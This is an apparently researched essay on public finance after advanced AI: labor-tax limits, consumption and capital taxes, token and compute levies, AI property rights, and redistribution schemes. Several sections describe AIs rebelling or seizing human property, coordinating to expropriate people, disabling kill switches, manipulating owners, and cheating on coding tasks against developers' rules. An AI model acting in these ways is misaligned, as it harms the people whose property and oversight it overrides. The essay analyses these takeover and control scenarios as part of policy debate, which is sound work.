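Economists mostly approve of this pattern. A tax on wages makes some people work less, but a tax on the return to savings costs people more the longer they wait to spend. Suppose a nurse saves $1,000 of her pay for 30 years at 5 percent interest and ends up with $4,322. If the state takes 30 percent of the interest each year, she earns 3.5 percent and ends up with $2,807, 35 percent less. Over 60 years she would lose 58 percent. If she had spent the $1,000 at once, the tax would have cost her nothing. Such a tax therefore discourages saving, which leaves less money for building machines.

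This argument concerns the normal return, which is just high enough to make an investment worthwhile. Rent, meaning income above that level, is a better target for taxes. Someone who owns a plot in a city center will still let it for $50,000 a year even if the state takes half.

A government can avoid taxing the normal return on machines by letting firms deduct the full cost of an investment at once. At a tax rate of 30 percent, a firm that spends $100 on a machine saves $30 in tax, so the machine costs it $70. If the machine brings in $110 a year later, the firm pays $33 in tax and keeps $77, still a 10 percent return on its $70. If the machine brings in $200, the government collects $60. For this to work, the government must also pay firms that lose money, which is hard in practice.

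Not every specialist accepts these conclusions. Diamond and Saez, for example, have recommended taxing capital income without sparing the normal return.

### How far revenue could fall

As the labor share falls, a given tax on labor income raises a smaller fraction of output, and raising the rate cannot make up the difference. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show that the most a labor tax can raise, as a fraction of output, is

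s / (1 + ε·s)

where s is the labor share and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when they keep less of their pay. If ε is 0.5, the formula gives these results:

| Labor share | Revenue from a 30% tax | Rate that raises the most | Most that the tax can raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18% of output | 77% | 46% of output |
| 30% | 9% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 3% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 99.5% | 1% |

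American governments together collect about 25 percent of GDP. With these numbers, a tax on labor alone could not raise that much if the labor share fell below 29 percent.

But a small share of a much larger economy can still be a lot of money. If output grew sixfold while the labor share fell from 60 to 10 percent, the 30 percent tax would bring in as much as before. ITIF relies on this point. In its model, the labor share would have to fall from 57 to 52 percent in one year before tax revenue dropped below the previous year's level. For the tax base to keep weakening over a decade, the share would have to fall to about 21 percent, which ITIF considers too extreme to plan for.

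An economy that grows 10 percent a year and taxes only labor would have about the same thresholds. If the economy grew 2 percent a year, a fall from 57 to just below 56 percent would cut revenue. ITIF's result is therefore reassuring if AI brings rapid growth, but not if it replaces workers without raising output much. And 21 percent would not be extreme if machines became able to do nearly all work.

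Stable revenue might also not be enough, because many voters would want more redistribution if capital owners became six times richer while pensions stood still.

### Taxing consumption while people are the consumers

Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, machines do most of the work, but people own them and buy what they make. A tax on consumption then becomes the main source of revenue.

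They show that a constant consumption tax works like a tax on labor income plus a one-time levy on existing wealth. If the consumption tax adds a fraction τ to prices, the equivalent rate on wages and wealth is τ/(1+τ), so a 25 percent tax on purchases matches a 20 percent tax on both. Suppose a man has $50,000 in savings and will earn $200,000 over the rest of his life, ignoring interest. With the purchase tax, his $250,000 buys goods worth $200,000 and the state gets $50,000. With a 20 percent tax on his wages and a single 20 percent levy on his savings, he also keeps $200,000. Adding interest would not change the comparison, because the tax rate is the same whenever he spends the money, so unlike the nurse he loses nothing by waiting.

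A wage tax never reaches an existing fortune, but a consumption tax reaches it when the owner or an heir spends the money. When nobody earns wages, the consumption tax is simply a levy on initial wealth. Suppose one person has $190,000 a year to spend from capital and another has $10,000, and the state divides the revenue equally between them:

| Tax added to prices | Richer person consumes | Poorer person consumes |
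|---|---|---|
| 0% | $190,000 | $10,000 |
| 25% | $172,000 | $28,000 |
| 100% | $145,000 | $55,000 |
| 900% | $109,000 | $91,000 |

In the model, the tax doesn't lead either person to save less, so the government could keep raising the rate until both consumed nearly the same amount. In practice, a 900 percent sales tax would drive people to smuggle, trade on the black market and make things at home. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that the United States could replace all its taxes with a consumption tax of 37.5 percent, since people consume about two thirds of national income. If owners reinvested so much that consumption fell to a fifth of national income, the rate would have to be 125 percent.

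The damage from a tax tends to grow with the square of its rate, so high rates would make it worthwhile to tax some goods more than others. A uniform tax raises the price of a dishwasher but doesn't tax the time spent washing dishes by hand. Korinek and Lockwood suggest higher taxes on goods used in time-consuming activities, and perhaps on digital services, which are easy to monitor.

If the consumption tax reached its practical limit, there would be a case for adding some tax on the normal return to capital. A very small tax barely changes saving, so it does almost no harm, while the money it moves from rich to poor helps right away. As the rate rises, the harm grows until it matches the benefit.

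Matthew Weinzierl of Harvard Business School considers a shift toward taxing consumption less dramatic than Korinek and Lockwood do. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), he points out that most rich countries already have a VAT, and that the American income tax already resembles a consumption tax for most households because they can deduct many kinds of saving. He worries more about people who lose their careers. He doubts that a universal basic income would help them enough and would rather use negative tax rates, which top up people's pay, to encourage meaningful work that pays little.

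### Harvesting from AI systems

Korinek and Lockwood's later stage begins when AI systems use much of what they produce. An AI might build power plants and data centers for itself and sell little to people. A consumption tax would then miss most of the economy, so the accounting question from the kitchen example would become a problem for government budgets.

The model has one AI that owns all capital and one representative human who owns none. Each year, the AI spends part of its output on its own goals, and the state cannot tax this spending. The state takes a fixed fraction τ of everything else, including the capital itself, and people live on that revenue. Whatever remains is next year's capital. Only human wellbeing counts. It depends on the logarithm of consumption, so going from $10,000 to $20,000 is worth as much as going from $1 million to $2 million. Next year's wellbeing counts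 a fraction β as much as this year's. The AI also values its own spending logarithmically, so it spends the same share of output whatever the tax.

Let G be the factor by which capital grows in a year after the AI's spending and before tax. Human consumption c and capital K are then

c_t = τ · G · K_t and K_(t+1) = (1−τ) · G · K_t

Applying the second equation year after year gives

c_t = τ · (1−τ)^t · G^(t+1) · K_0

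The logarithm of consumption is therefore ln τ + t · ln(1−τ), plus terms that do not contain the tax. Adding up all years, with year t weighted by β^t, gives

ln τ / (1−β) + β · ln(1−τ) / (1−β)²

This sum is largest when 1/τ = β / [(1−β)(1−τ)], which simplifies to

τ = 1 − β

If people discount the future by 4 percent a year, β is 0.96 and the best rate is 4 percent. The formula for the best rate does not include G, so the rate does not depend on how productive the AI is.

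To see what is at stake, suppose AI capital is worth $100,000 per person and grows by 20 percent a year before tax. Each person then consumes:

| Harvest rate | First year | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2,400 | $12,100 | $311,000 | $7.95 million |
| 4% | $4,800 | $19,800 | $335,000 | $5.67 million |
| 10% | $12,000 | $25,900 | $121,000 | $563,000 |

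The 10 percent harvest gives people more than the 4 percent harvest for about 14 years and then falls far behind. The 2 percent harvest overtakes the 4 percent harvest after about 34 years, but by then people are rich and the extra money adds little. By the model's measure, harvesting 2 percent is as bad as harvesting 4 percent and losing 18 percent of consumption every year, and harvesting 10 percent is as bad as losing 47 percent.

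The 4 percent rate applies to the whole stock of capital, not just its growth. In the first year, capital grows from $100,000 to $120,000 and the state takes $4,800, which is 24 percent of the gain. If capital grew by only 3 percent a year, taking 4 percent a year would shrink it.

The 4 percent figure also depends on the assumption of logarithmic utility. Korinek and Lockwood consider it more realistic to assume that people are less willing to postpone consumption than this implies. If the elasticity that measures their willingness is 0.5 instead of 1, and capital grows by 20 percent a year, the best rate is about 11 percent. If capital doubled every year, the same formula would give 31 percent, because people who expect to be much richer soon would want more of the money now. The 4 percent figure is therefore not a good estimate for very fast growth.

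Korinek and Lockwood think corporate income tax could be the starting point for taxing an AI's resources, since it already applies to owners that are not human. But companies can deduct interest and the wear on their machines, which roughly exempts the normal return on investment, and an AI that reinvested nearly everything might report little profit. The tax would therefore need a much broader base. A charity or government that ran the AI for people's benefit could pay out 4 percent of the AI's resources each year without any tax.

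Weinzierl doubts that taxation would mean much if people no longer controlled the AI, because the AI would have no reason to let them tax it. In the model the state always collects its taxes, and whether it could in reality is a separate question of enforcement. If people kept control, Weinzierl would worry less than Korinek and Lockwood about the harm from taxing capital, because he expects lost investment to matter little amid the abundance AI would bring. He also thinks taxing the people who gained most would help maintain public support for the political system, which is how he explains why most countries already tax dividends and profits.

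### Taxes on tokens, robots and compute

Korinek and Lockwood use the two stages to sort the many proposals for taxing AI. The most important distinction is whether a tax falls on something people consume or on something used to produce other things.

| Proposal | While people are the main consumers | Once AIs own most capital |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on tokens, digital services or robot services | Sound, if businesses are exempt | Reaches only what people buy |
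| Tax on robots or compute | Discourages useful investment | A main way to reach the AIs' capital |
| Windfall clause | Useful, if companies sign before they get rich | A possible basis for later sharing |

A token tax charges for each token an AI model reads or writes, where a token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word. A windfall clause is a company's voluntary promise to share exceptionally large profits. Korinek and Lockwood also favor public wealth funds and broad ownership of AI companies, partly because these pay most when AI succeeds and labor tax revenue shrinks.

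The exemption for businesses matters because a tax on production can make firms choose a wasteful method. Suppose a company can get a report written with $100 of AI use or $108 of a clerk's time. A 10 percent token tax raises the cost of AI to $110, so the company hires the clerk. The state collects no tax on the report, which now takes $8 more of society's resources. Some supporters of these taxes want this result because the clerk keeps her job. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz argue that taxing machines that replace labor can steer inventors toward tools that help workers, which may be worth some waste while redistribution is costly. They find that such a tax no longer has this benefit once labor has lost most of its value.

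ITIF opposes any tax on tokens, compute or automation because it would make productive technology more expensive, especially for small firms. It compares a compute tax to taxing tractors during the agricultural revolution. Korinek and Lockwood largely agree about business use, and compare such a tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, which had no part in the analysis.) ITIF's argument is much weaker against a tax on consumer chatbots, because someone who pays an AI to write a birthday poem is consuming, much like someone who buys a cinema ticket.

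According to ITIF, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has discussed a token tax, and OpenAI has suggested that governments may need to raise taxes on capital gains and corporate income and add levies on returns from AI. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable, while five profitable technology companies received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

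Members of Congress had begun to propose AI taxes by the summer of 2026. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reported proposals ranging from token taxes to an excise tax on the energy that data centers use. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would spend token tax revenue on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. By Korinek and Lockwood's test, a token tax is sound only if it exempts tokens that businesses use.

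Senator Bernie Sanders would instead have companies with at least $200 million in AI revenue pay a special tax in shares, until the public owned half of the leading developers. Infostart's *AI- és robotadót szorgalmaznak* (2026), a Hungarian report on the American debate, also describes Senator Mark Kelly's plan to tax digital advertising, the use of data and AI companies' excess profits. Sanders's plan resembles the levy on initial wealth, which in theory does no damage if nobody expects a second one. But investors who had just lost half of a company might well expect another, and Korinek and Lockwood consider such levies impractical for this reason.

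In November 2026, Senator Ron Wyden released a draft tax on the gross receipts of data centers, which would also remove several of their tax breaks. Senator Mark Warner's narrower plan would only stop AI data centers from deducting most of their investment at once. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), a law firm's article, reports an estimate that Warner's plan would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. That is about $3 billion a year, or 4 percent of the tax breaks that the five technology companies received in 2025. In the example of the $100 machine, the immediate deduction spares the normal return from tax, so removing it would discourage some investment. But a company that borrows to build a data center can also deduct the interest, and the two deductions together can turn the tax into a subsidy, which Warner's plan would reduce.

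In November, European Council President António Costa revived an older idea by proposing a 3 percent tax on large companies' EU revenue from online advertising, digital marketplaces and user data. A company with a 5 percent profit margin would lose 60 percent of its profit if all its revenue were taxed, according to an opponent's column in Townhall, *Brussels’ Spending Ambitions Are No Excuse to Tax American Innovation* (2026). After Britain introduced a 2 percent tax in 2020, Google added a 2 percent surcharge to British advertising and Amazon raised its fees for sellers. Korinek and Lockwood approve of digital services taxes when consumers are the buyers. Costa's tax would fall largely on businesses that advertise or sell online, so it fails their test for much the same reason as a token tax on companies.

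### Taxing capital or taxing consumption

When Trammell and Patel called for a worldwide, progressive tax on capital, the economist Tom Holden objected that a consumption tax could also equalize incomes after tax. Trammell accepted this and added a note that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving in an economy that runs on capital alone.

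A capital tax would do more damage there than it does today. In the earlier example of machines that build machines, owners reinvest $24 of the $30 that every $100 of machines produces each year, so the stock of machines grows 14 percent a year after wear. Suppose the state takes $5 a year for every $100 of machines and gives it to people who spend it. The owners then reinvest $20 instead of $24, and growth falls to 10 percent. After 50 years, the economy is about a sixth of the size it would have been without the tax. With a 100 percent consumption tax instead, the owners still reinvest $24, and half of the $6 they spend goes to the state. This raises $3 instead of $5 in the first year, but more than the capital tax from the sixteenth year on.

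Trammell and Patel still prefer to tax capital because, under a flat consumption tax, people who save more would eventually own almost everything, even if everybody ate equally well. Trammell therefore wants future taxes to take a larger fraction of large fortunes than of small ones. A progressive consumption tax could do that in principle, but if governments could not commit to steady rates, the rich might delay spending until rates fell.

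They consider large inheritances an especially good target for taxes. People would have spent around half of what they leave behind if they had lived longer, so taxing it when they die should reduce saving by less than taxing them while they are alive.

Albrecht objects that workers, not owners, would pay much of a capital tax in the decades before full automation. If savers refuse to save unless they earn a certain return after tax, the tax means machines must earn more before tax, so firms use fewer of them and wages fall.

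The production function from the first section shows how large this effect could be. Suppose machines lose 15 percent of their value a year and savers insist on 5 percent after tax. With an elasticity of 2, capital then grows until it reaches 36 times its initial level, and wages triple. If the state takes half of the return after depreciation, machines must earn 25 percent a year instead of 20. Capital then stops growing at 7 times its initial level, and wages are 44 percent lower than without the tax. Even if workers received all the revenue, they would be a quarter worse off. With an elasticity of 1, wages would be only 14 percent lower, and the revenue would make up for nearly all of the loss. The easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more a capital tax hurts them, but easy replacement is why Trammell and Patel want the tax.

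This calculation assumes that savers never accept a return below 5 percent. Owners also cannot take back money they have already spent on a data center, so they bear most of a new tax for the first few years. Once machines can do everything, wages hardly matter, so Albrecht's objection becomes the objection about growth. He notes that governments could still tax consumption or land.

### Capital that can leave and land that cannot

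A single country would find it hard to tax capital even if its voters wanted to. Suppose an investor has $1 million in each of two countries and one of them raises its tax. She cannot move a factory, but she can put all new money into the other country. If her capital earns 5 percent a year, she will have twice as much there as in the country that raised its tax after about eight years. If it earns 100 percent a year, this takes less than a year.

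Fast depreciation has the same effect. AI chips lose value much faster than most capital, for which the traditional estimate is 5 to 10 percent a year. At the 30 percent mentioned earlier, an investor who had equal amounts in two countries and replaced worn-out chips only in the low-tax one would have twice as much there as in the other after little more than a year, even without growth. Today investors also need skilled workers, who move less readily than money. Robot factories wouldn't need those workers, so they could be built almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or space.

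Countries can agree on a common tax, and powerful ones can punish those that refuse. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. Such threats work partly because a tax haven's economy can grow only as large as its workforce allows. If capital could grow without workers, a haven might outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it. Trammell and Patel have a faint hope that AI could monitor agreements and make commitments credible.

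A consumption tax is less exposed to this problem, because it depends on where people live, and people care more about that than about where their factories are. It would not raise money from an AI that bought no consumer goods. Korinek and Lockwood's harvesting model has only one economy, so the AI in it cannot move elsewhere.

Land and minerals cannot leave, and taxing them does not reduce their supply. But the state cannot take more than they earn. If a field rents for $1,000 a year and the tax is $1,100, nobody will want to own it. Natural resources receive at most about 5 percent of world income, so even a 100 percent tax on that income would raise, as a share of total income, at most about a fifth of what American governments collect now. City land would add to this, but much of its value comes from being near other people or businesses, which could move.

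Korinek and Lockwood would therefore also look for rent in radio spectrum, satellite orbits, datasets that nobody can copy and the monopoly profits of AI companies. But high profits are not always rent. If investors put $100 million into each of ten startups, and nine become worthless while the tenth reaches a value of $1.1 billion, the tenth appears to earn an enormous rent. The investors have made only 10 percent overall. A 50 percent tax on the winner's gain would turn that into a 40 percent loss, and they would probably not fund the next ten.

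The limit on resource taxes might not be permanent. Trammell and Patel expect nearly all income to go to the owners of natural resources once solar panels and robot factories have filled the available land, though this may take a very long time. A land tax could then fund almost all government spending.

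## Whether property rights and public transfers would be enforced

Today the state makes landowners pay land tax and removes squatters who refuse to leave. If no one did this, the tax would raise no money and the land would not be worth owning. Rents, dividends and pensions therefore all depend on whom the courts and the police obey, and superhuman AI could change that.

### What stands behind a share

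A share is a record on a computer. When an ordinary American investor owns shares, the company's register usually lists a central depository's nominee instead of her. The depository records how many shares each broker holds, and her broker records how many belong to her.

A shareholder can rarely force a company to pay a dividend, but a majority of shareholders can vote the directors out. If the old directors refuse to leave, the shareholders can go to court. Once a judge confirms the vote, banks stop accepting the old directors' signatures, and if the directors barricade themselves in the building, the police remove them. This requires records the court can trust, a judge the company does not control, and officials with more force than the directors have.

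When shareholders vote out a company's directors, the police seldom have to enforce the vote, because directors cannot run a company alone. Accountants, engineers and guards stop taking orders from people who no longer have legal authority. If AI systems did all of that work and obeyed only the old chief executive, the vote might change nothing inside the company. The police would have to take control of the machines by force, which would be hard if the company's AI was better than theirs.

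Ownership records could also become unreliable, because AI makes it easy to forge documents, voices and video. An investor could lose her shares if someone altered her broker's records and produced a convincing recording of her agreeing to a sale, even if the courts were still trying to protect her.

### Why AIs might not respect ownership

Trammell and Patel's forecast of widening inequality assumes that courts will protect shares indefinitely. Zvi's reply quotes several people who find this assumption bizarre. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone, compares it to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says that ownership has not held up well through changes this large in the past. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit considers faith in shares a second stage of wishful thinking,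 which people reach after they stop believing their labor will always be valuable.

One argument is that property is safe only if someone stronger than the thief is willing to protect it. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because the Aztecs could not stop them. If AIs became stronger than every government, nobody could make them return a factory they had seized, so ownership would survive only if the AIs allowed it.

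An AI that followed the law might still leave people with little. It could persuade owners to sign their property away, as a skilled fraudster does with a confused pensioner, and the contracts might be valid. People could also lose their property in a good outcome, because an AI that cared about everyone might see no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it came to power.

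Physical distance would make some claims unenforceable. Writers on AI sometimes imagine shareholders who own galaxies, and Zvi asks how anyone would collect a tax on a galaxy. Light takes about 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, so a court order sent from Earth would take at least that long to arrive.

### Why ownership might carry over

Existing institutions might also survive because nobody has the time or the wish to replace them. If developers succeed in training AIs to obey the law and defer to a company's board, and these AIs help train their successors to do the same, the AIs would respect shareholders' rights much as a conscientious employee does. Most people who run companies and governments own a great deal, so they would have little reason to abolish property. A chief executive who wanted the AIs to serve him alone would have to get the change past his researchers,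 his shareholders and the government.

This argument depends on training methods that do not yet work reliably. Today's AIs sometimes cheat on programming tasks against their developers' rules, so they might also break the rules on ownership once nobody could check. The chief executive might also need the help of only a few people, whom he could buy off with a stake in the result.

OpenAI once told investors that it would be wise to view their money as a kind of donation. Its reason, according to the journalist Garrison Lovely, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, was that nobody could be sure "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". The warning no longer appears on OpenAI's web page *Our structure*. Since a reorganization in October 2025, all of its owners have held ordinary stock. The nonprofit foundation that controls the company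 also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

A warrant that pays out around 2040 is worth something only if share prices and courts still matter then. But lawyers write contracts for the legal system they know, so the warrant is weak evidence of what the company expects. OpenAI said it dropped its earlier limit on investors' profits because the limit made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many strong AGI companies.

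### AIs that own property themselves

Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs would protect human property if they had property of their own. Whether one AI dominates is also central to this argument. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, the job-automation company that Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil run. He proposes rights only for AIs that pursue consistent goals across many situations, not for current systems. Under his proposal, these AIs could refuse work, earn wages, sign contracts and own land or shares. People could no longer own them, but could still own land, chip makers and the companies that develop AI.

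Suppose an AI wants only paperclips and could buy 10 million with its wages. If it rebels, it has a 5 percent chance of getting 100 million and otherwise gets none. That is 5 million on average, so it is better off working. An AI that is not allowed to own anything gets no paperclips from working, so it is better off rebelling even with a 5 percent chance of success. But if the chance rose to 20 percent, the AI with wages would rebel too.

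The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein reach a similar proposal by another route. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, describe the current relationship as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. With made-up numbers, it looks like this:

| | AIs keep the peace | AIs attack |
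|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 5 each | People 0, AIs 6 |
| People attack | People 6, AIs 0 | 2 each |

If AIs could make contracts, own property and sue, the two sides could trade repeatedly. If this raised the value of peace from 5 to 8 for each side, neither would gain by attacking a peaceful partner, since that yields only 6. Attacking would still be the best response to an attack, so trade would make peace stable but not certain.

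Salib and Goldstein's argument requires AIs to want something from people. When a reader asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything, they answered that this depends partly on whether people keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing some goods. A comparative advantage alone would be little help, since the gains from trading with people might become tiny.

Assadi's argument does not depend on people being useful. He asks why the other 49 states do not seize everything in Alaska, which he values at about $1 trillion, excluding federal property. They could change the Constitution and would easily win a war. He thinks they don't mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next and would stop working and investing.

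In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Assadi cites the Bolsheviks as a warning. They nationalized industry without compensation between 1918 and 1921 and took peasants' crops. He says industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so nationalization cannot explain the whole collapse.

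### How strong the deterrent would be

The force of Assadi's argument depends partly on how much people own. Suppose people own 10 percent of all wealth and equally rich AIs own the rest. If the AIs seize the human part and divide it equally, each becomes 11 percent richer. Seizure is not worthwhile if it adds more than a 10 percent risk that an AI will later lose everything in the same way. If people own 90 percent, each AI becomes ten times richer, and only a risk above 90 percent would deter it. In this simple case, the risk needed to deter seizure equals the fraction of wealth that people own. It would be lower if seizure also damaged the economy, as Assadi expects.

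Zvi objects that AIs with property rights would end up with nearly all the capital even if they respected human property. Suppose AIs start with 1 percent of capital and reinvest enough to grow their holdings by 20 percent a year, while people spend more and grow theirs by 10 percent. The AIs will own half after about 53 years and 98 percent after 100. But people will be about 150 times richer after 53 years than at the start, so their shrinking share need not harm them.

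By the rule above, people's property also becomes safer as their share shrinks. The danger is greatest early on, when people own almost everything, although they may still have the force to defend it then. Zvi thinks AIs might coordinate to take human wealth if people did not lose it fast enough. He notes that groups with little power but a large part of the wealth have often had it taken from them.

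In the interview, Filan doubts that AIs would see themselves as being in the same position as people. He argues that expropriating Alaskans would alarm every other producer because Alaskans produce things. If people produced nothing, AIs could adopt the rule that only producers keep their property. Assadi replies that older AIs will become obsolete too, so an AI that has saved for decades and expects better models to replace it would be foolish to support a rule that takes property from those who no longer produce.

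This reply works only if AIs expect to become obsolete, and they would not fear that if they or their owners could keep upgrading them. Assadi asks why people could not be upgraded too. Filan answers that AIs are easier to modify because researchers can record the data they learned from and inspect every artificial neuron.

### Rules that leave people out

Most of Assadi's essay considers how AIs could stop respecting human property rights and still keep the benefits of property. A single AI that could defeat everyone could do this without fearing anyone else's reaction. Assadi thinks an AI could become that powerful only through a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI software ever faster on existing chips. In the model he uses, an explosion happens if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency.

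He thinks there is maybe a 50 percent chance that recent AI research has met this condition. But the supply of chips and training data was also growing at the time, and during an explosion there would be no time to build many more chips or collect much outside data. His personal estimate of the chance of an explosion is therefore 5 to 10 percent.

Many AIs could also act as one if they coordinated perfectly. Assadi doubts that they could, because even fully rational parties hide information from each other and have trouble making binding promises. AIs might jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce an agreement, but one side could hide a back door in it. His argument is weaker if most of the AIs are copies of one model, because copies might make the same choice without negotiating.

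The harder case is a rule under which AIs respect each other's property and take everyone else's. Assadi answers that most natural dividing lines between groups never lead to war, and that a small trader is safe beside a giant company. Amazon does not take an ice cream seller's cart, for example, even though he has none of its lawyers or software. But the seller and Amazon are subject to the same courts, and Assadi accepts that expropriation has been more common between groups that do not share a legal system.

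Even then, dispossession was often incomplete. The British let some Indian royal houses keep their lands until 1948. He finds the American treatment of the Cherokees worse, but also irrational. Under a policy dating back to Thomas Jefferson, the Cherokees had taken up modern farming, which needed less land than hunting, and had signed treaties. Andrew Jackson's government removed them anyway, which made other tribes distrust American offers and made later wars more costly.

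The Cherokee case can also support the opposite conclusion. Settlers who took Cherokee land went on respecting each other's deeds, and American property law did not collapse. The losses fell mostly on outsiders, so the settlers, who considered themselves a separate group, evidently had little fear that their own property would be taken next.

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which total expropriation benefited those who carried it out. Europeans around 1800 met a small population there that had lost much of its technology and had no authorities to negotiate with. He concludes that people would be in most danger if a powerful society of AIs appeared suddenly and stood apart from ours, and that a slow transition, with many kinds of AI working inside human companies, would be safer. He also thinks that denying AIs any rights would set them apart as a group with a common enemy.

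Assadi argues that companies would try harder to build trustworthy AIs if they could recover their training costs only from AIs that chose to repay them. But a company that can own its AI has no commercial reason to free it, so a law would have to require companies to do so, and companies in countries without such a law would have an advantage.

### Why states support people who do not work

People without property need governments to keep paying them, even if courts perfectly protect everyone else's shares. Governments support citizens partly out of conviction and partly because it benefits the state. For example, a state might spend $150,000 on a girl's schooling and collect $400,000 in taxes over her career. Once machines do all the work, her schooling brings in no tax revenue, while the same money spent on chips still earns a return. Medieval lords similarly gained little from peasants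 who could read.

Workers could also make demands. Trammell and Ho (2026) write in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that industry needed workers who lived in cities and could read, which also made it easier for them to organize and strike. Democracy and the welfare state grew under these conditions and might not outlast them. Trammell and Patel trace the argument to the economists Acemoglu and Robinson and to Ben Garfinkel, who concluded that people would lose political power after losing economic power.

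Competition between states might make this worse. Suppose two countries have equal stocks of machines, which grow by 20 percent a year if the owners reinvest everything. One country gives a fifth of that growth to its citizens, so its stock grows by 16 percent. After 20 years, its rival has about twice as many machines, including military ones. But if 1 percent of the growth were enough to support everyone, the gap would be only about 3 percent. A very rich country could therefore support its citizens without falling far behind a rival, as long as the people in charge want to.

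Trammell and Ho point out that essentially every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labor the market values little, including the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly. They see no law of nature that would end these payments. This is good evidence that a state can keep paying people who produce nothing, but weaker evidence about a state in which nobody produces anything, because many of today's pensioners paid taxes for decades and they vote alongside workers who expect to grow old.

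Oil states are a closer comparison, since much of their revenue does not depend on their citizens' work. Norway uses its oil fund to pay for public services, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil. Its example suggests only that institutions that are already good can survive this kind of revenue.

### Leverage without work

Trammell and Patel think that citizens could keep some power after losing their economic role. They write that power may come from being necessary for production or from being able to destroy, and that AI might give many more people the ability to destroy, for example by helping them engineer viruses. A worker who threatened to release a virus unless he received $100,000 a year would be a criminal today, but they attribute this to politics, not technology. They hope that societies can find a milder arrangement that gives people enough power to demand a say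 in laws and budgets. People would have to maintain this power deliberately, they suggest, just as they had to take up exercise once their jobs no longer kept them fit.

Zvi, who finds Kulveit's criticism of this idea convincing, expects people's share of the capacity for violence to fall to zero along with their share of capital. Their threats would then stop working, and they would lose control over the state. Anything that people without capital received would be charity, whether from a government or a rich donor.

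Weak groups can still hurt a stronger attacker. Assadi reminds Filan that insurgents often inflict heavy damage on armies they cannot beat, and Filan adds that rich AIs would own more that people could destroy, though they might also be much better at protecting it. Trammell and Patel themselves warn that a ruler with a robot army could suppress a revolt without popular support.

Even if the threats worked, they would be a poor replacement for strikes. A striking worker only has to stay home, and she can return the next day. Someone who threatens to release a virus must be ready to kill innocent people, and a state would have good reason to arrest him before he could negotiate.

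### From gifts to machines that people can switch off

If power over production matters, then who controls the capital matters as well as who receives the money. Trammell and Ho use this to put the main proposals for redistribution in order, from those that give people the least control to those that give them the most:

| Proposal | What each person has | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of capital | Owners who keep giving because the others would stop cooperating with anyone who quit |
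| Universal basic income | A regular payment and a vote | A state that still answers to voters and can still tax companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A vote in a state that owns shares | Courts that enforce the state's shares, and politicians who pass on the dividends |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Courts that protect small shareholders, and limits on selling |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Shares, and a device that can shut down particular machines | Switches that nobody can disable, and owners who rarely use them |

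Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes to rely on philanthropy. They discuss it because universal basic income has a milder form of its weakness. Rich people pay taxes today partly because other taxpayers fund the courts that would punish them for cheating, and no one wants to be the one caught. A shock could upset such an arrangement. Unlike recipients of philanthropy, recipients of a basic income would also have the law and their votes to protect them.

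Owning shares helps most when a company moves abroad. If a robot maker moved its factories from Ohio to a tax haven, Ohio's citizens would lose the tax revenue that paid for their basic income, but a wealth fund or a citizen with shares would still have a claim on the dividends. That claim would help only if courts in the new country recognized it.

A hostile government could end a basic income by changing one law, or spend a wealth fund's dividends on the army, since it already controls the money. To abolish basic capital, it would have to take shares from millions of people, who would notice and could sue. However, Trammell and Ho point out that a democratic wealth fund might give citizens more influence over companies than scattered small holdings would, because it could vote as one large shareholder. Citizens' influence would also depend on whether the shares carried votes.

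A government could instead pay people cash and let them buy shares themselves. Trammell and Ho compare giving people shares rather than cash to giving them food stamps rather than cash. Cash lets people decide for themselves, but some would save too little, perhaps because they are used to living on wages and trusting the state. A scheme that handed out shares might have to restrict sales for the same reason. Wide ownership may also protect people other than the owners, since a few people with huge fleets of autonomous drones could threaten everyone. A large fund may also be able to invest in private companies that are closed to small savers.

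Trammell and Ho use kill switches as an extreme example of direct control over capital. The state would give each citizen some valuable equipment and a way to stop or even destroy it. Suppose 200 million adults could each turn off an equal part of the country's machines. If one of them did so, nobody would notice, but if 50 million did, a quarter of the machines would stop, much as in a large strike. Unlike a shareholder's vote, the threat would not depend on a judge to enforce it.

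The scheme would depend on the switch, which whoever ran the machines would have every reason to disconnect. An AI able to ignore a court could probably find a way to do so. A thief or foreign government that gained control of millions of switches could hold the country to ransom, and Trammell and Ho warn of immense risks if critical infrastructure were fitted with ways to destroy it. A state that wanted to try this would have to build the switches into the machines while people still controlled the factories.

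## What GDP, prices and money would measure

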